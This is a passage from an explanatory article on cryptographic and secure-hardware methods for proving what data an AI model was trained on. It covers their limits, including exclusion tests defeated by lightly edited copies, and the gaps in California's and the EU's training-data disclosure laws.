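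An outsider has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and someone has to inspect the program to confirm that it can't load data it doesn't measure. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that an attacker may control all the software outside the sealed area, but they exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the graphics processor. This exclusion is a problem when the developer under scrutiny owns the data centre, because it has physical access to the machines. Renting them from a cloud company that has no stake in the model would reduce the risk.

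The four systems prove quite different things:

| System | What a valid result establishes | What an outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ZKPROV | The provider has a signed dataset description and has committed to some change in the weights | That the provider trained on that dataset |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | The committed data and declared settings lead from the starting model to the released one | The starting model |
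| Training Witnesses | The recorded steps very probably used the recorded data | The recording program on the trainer's machine |
| PAL\*M | A certain program turned the hashed inputs into the hashed output | The chip makers, the program and the building's security |

Akgül and colleagues also combined two of these approaches by running their data sampler in secure hardware, which added 3 to 6 per cent to training time. Secure hardware currently seems the most practical choice for large models, but its guarantee depends on the security of the chips and the reliability of the people guarding them.

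### A sound proof about laundered data

In the earlier example, a supplier sold two million scraped repair-forum posts as advice by its own technicians. A developer buys the posts in good faith and puts them in a Merkle tree, listing the supplier as the source and a licence that allows training. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the posts and publishes a proof of every step.

The proof verifies because the model did come from those bytes and each entry did carry a permitted licence label. But the record of who wrote the posts was lost before the developer computed the first hash, so the commitment covers only the bytes and labels that remained. More rigorous proofs would not help, and neither would secure hardware, which would certify the same false label.

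### Exclusion tests and lightly edited copies

A forum's owner is more likely to discover the laundering with an exclusion test, which checks that a text is absent from the training data. The short proofs in an ordinary Merkle tree can't support this test, but Liu and Sharma's software does, by recording a hash for every overlapping run of tokens of a fixed length. The owner can hash the forum's posts the same way and look for matches. If the supplier didn't change the wording, the test will find the posts, however they were labelled.

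The test finds only exact matches. Suppose the runs are 50 tokens long and a forum post has 800 tokens. If the supplier changes every fiftieth token, every run contains a changed token and none of the hashes match. The post would appear to be absent, although the developer trained on a copy with 98 per cent of its tokens intact. A cleaning script that replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones could also break many of the matches by accident.

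Shorter runs are harder to evade but produce more false alarms. Many unrelated repair guides probably contain some version of "turn off the power before you remove the cover", so a match on those words wouldn't show that anyone had copied the forum. A negative result shows only that certain exact strings of tokens are missing from the record, which isn't enough to establish a developer's claim that a model "was not trained on" a forum's posts.

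Secure hardware could help by running a near-duplicate search over the committed data and signing the result, without showing the data to the forum's owner. PAL\*M already covers signed statistics about datasets, so adding this search would be a natural extension. The search would catch the post with 16 changed tokens but probably not a thorough paraphrase.

The forum's owner could also ask an auditor to use the posts as test texts in Liang and colleagues' system. If the model predicts the posts unusually well, it may have memorised them. But models don't memorise everything they train on, so an ordinary score wouldn't prove that the developer didn't use the posts.

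### What the disclosure laws require

Lawmakers have so far asked for descriptions of training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets. These cover sources, size, processing and synthetic data, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary that includes the types of data and whether any of it is copyrighted. Shen and colleagues' inventory of the two laws' requirements lists no dataset hash, signed record or cryptographic proof.

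In January 2026, Shen and colleagues argued that policies of this kind suffer from three fallacies, including a "specification gap" between the required disclosures and the policy's aims. Even if a summary correctly states that a corpus contains personal information, a forum user can't tell from it whether her own posts are included. She needs what they call membership access, a yes or no answer about a particular document. They say the remedy is either to require more disclosure or to develop technology that can verify claims while revealing less. Exclusion tests and zero-knowledge proofs are attempts at such technology.

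The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks for accuracy. Shen and colleagues distinguish whether a developer used the data it listed from whether the list is complete. Completeness is very hard to verify from outside, because a tester has to know what to look for. Verifiable Fine-Tuning and Training Witnesses are most useful here, since they can expose undeclared data without anyone having to guess what it was. They can't confirm that people consented to the use of their data or that data workers received the reported pay. Shen and colleagues expect challenges to claims about consent and pay to come from consumers, workers and vendors who know the claims are false.

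Even accurate disclosures may not change what developers do or what the public understands, a problem called the impact gap. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people find the large volume of mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. A cryptographic proof would help an ordinary reader even less than a written summary. It would mainly help a regulator or court that had a specific claim to test and the power to act on the result.

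These systems are probably best used to back up a few important claims, such as a promise to exclude one publisher's articles, with written summaries covering the rest. The developer would have to plan for this before training, because Training Witnesses and secure hardware create their evidence during the run, and it can't be created later if someone sues.
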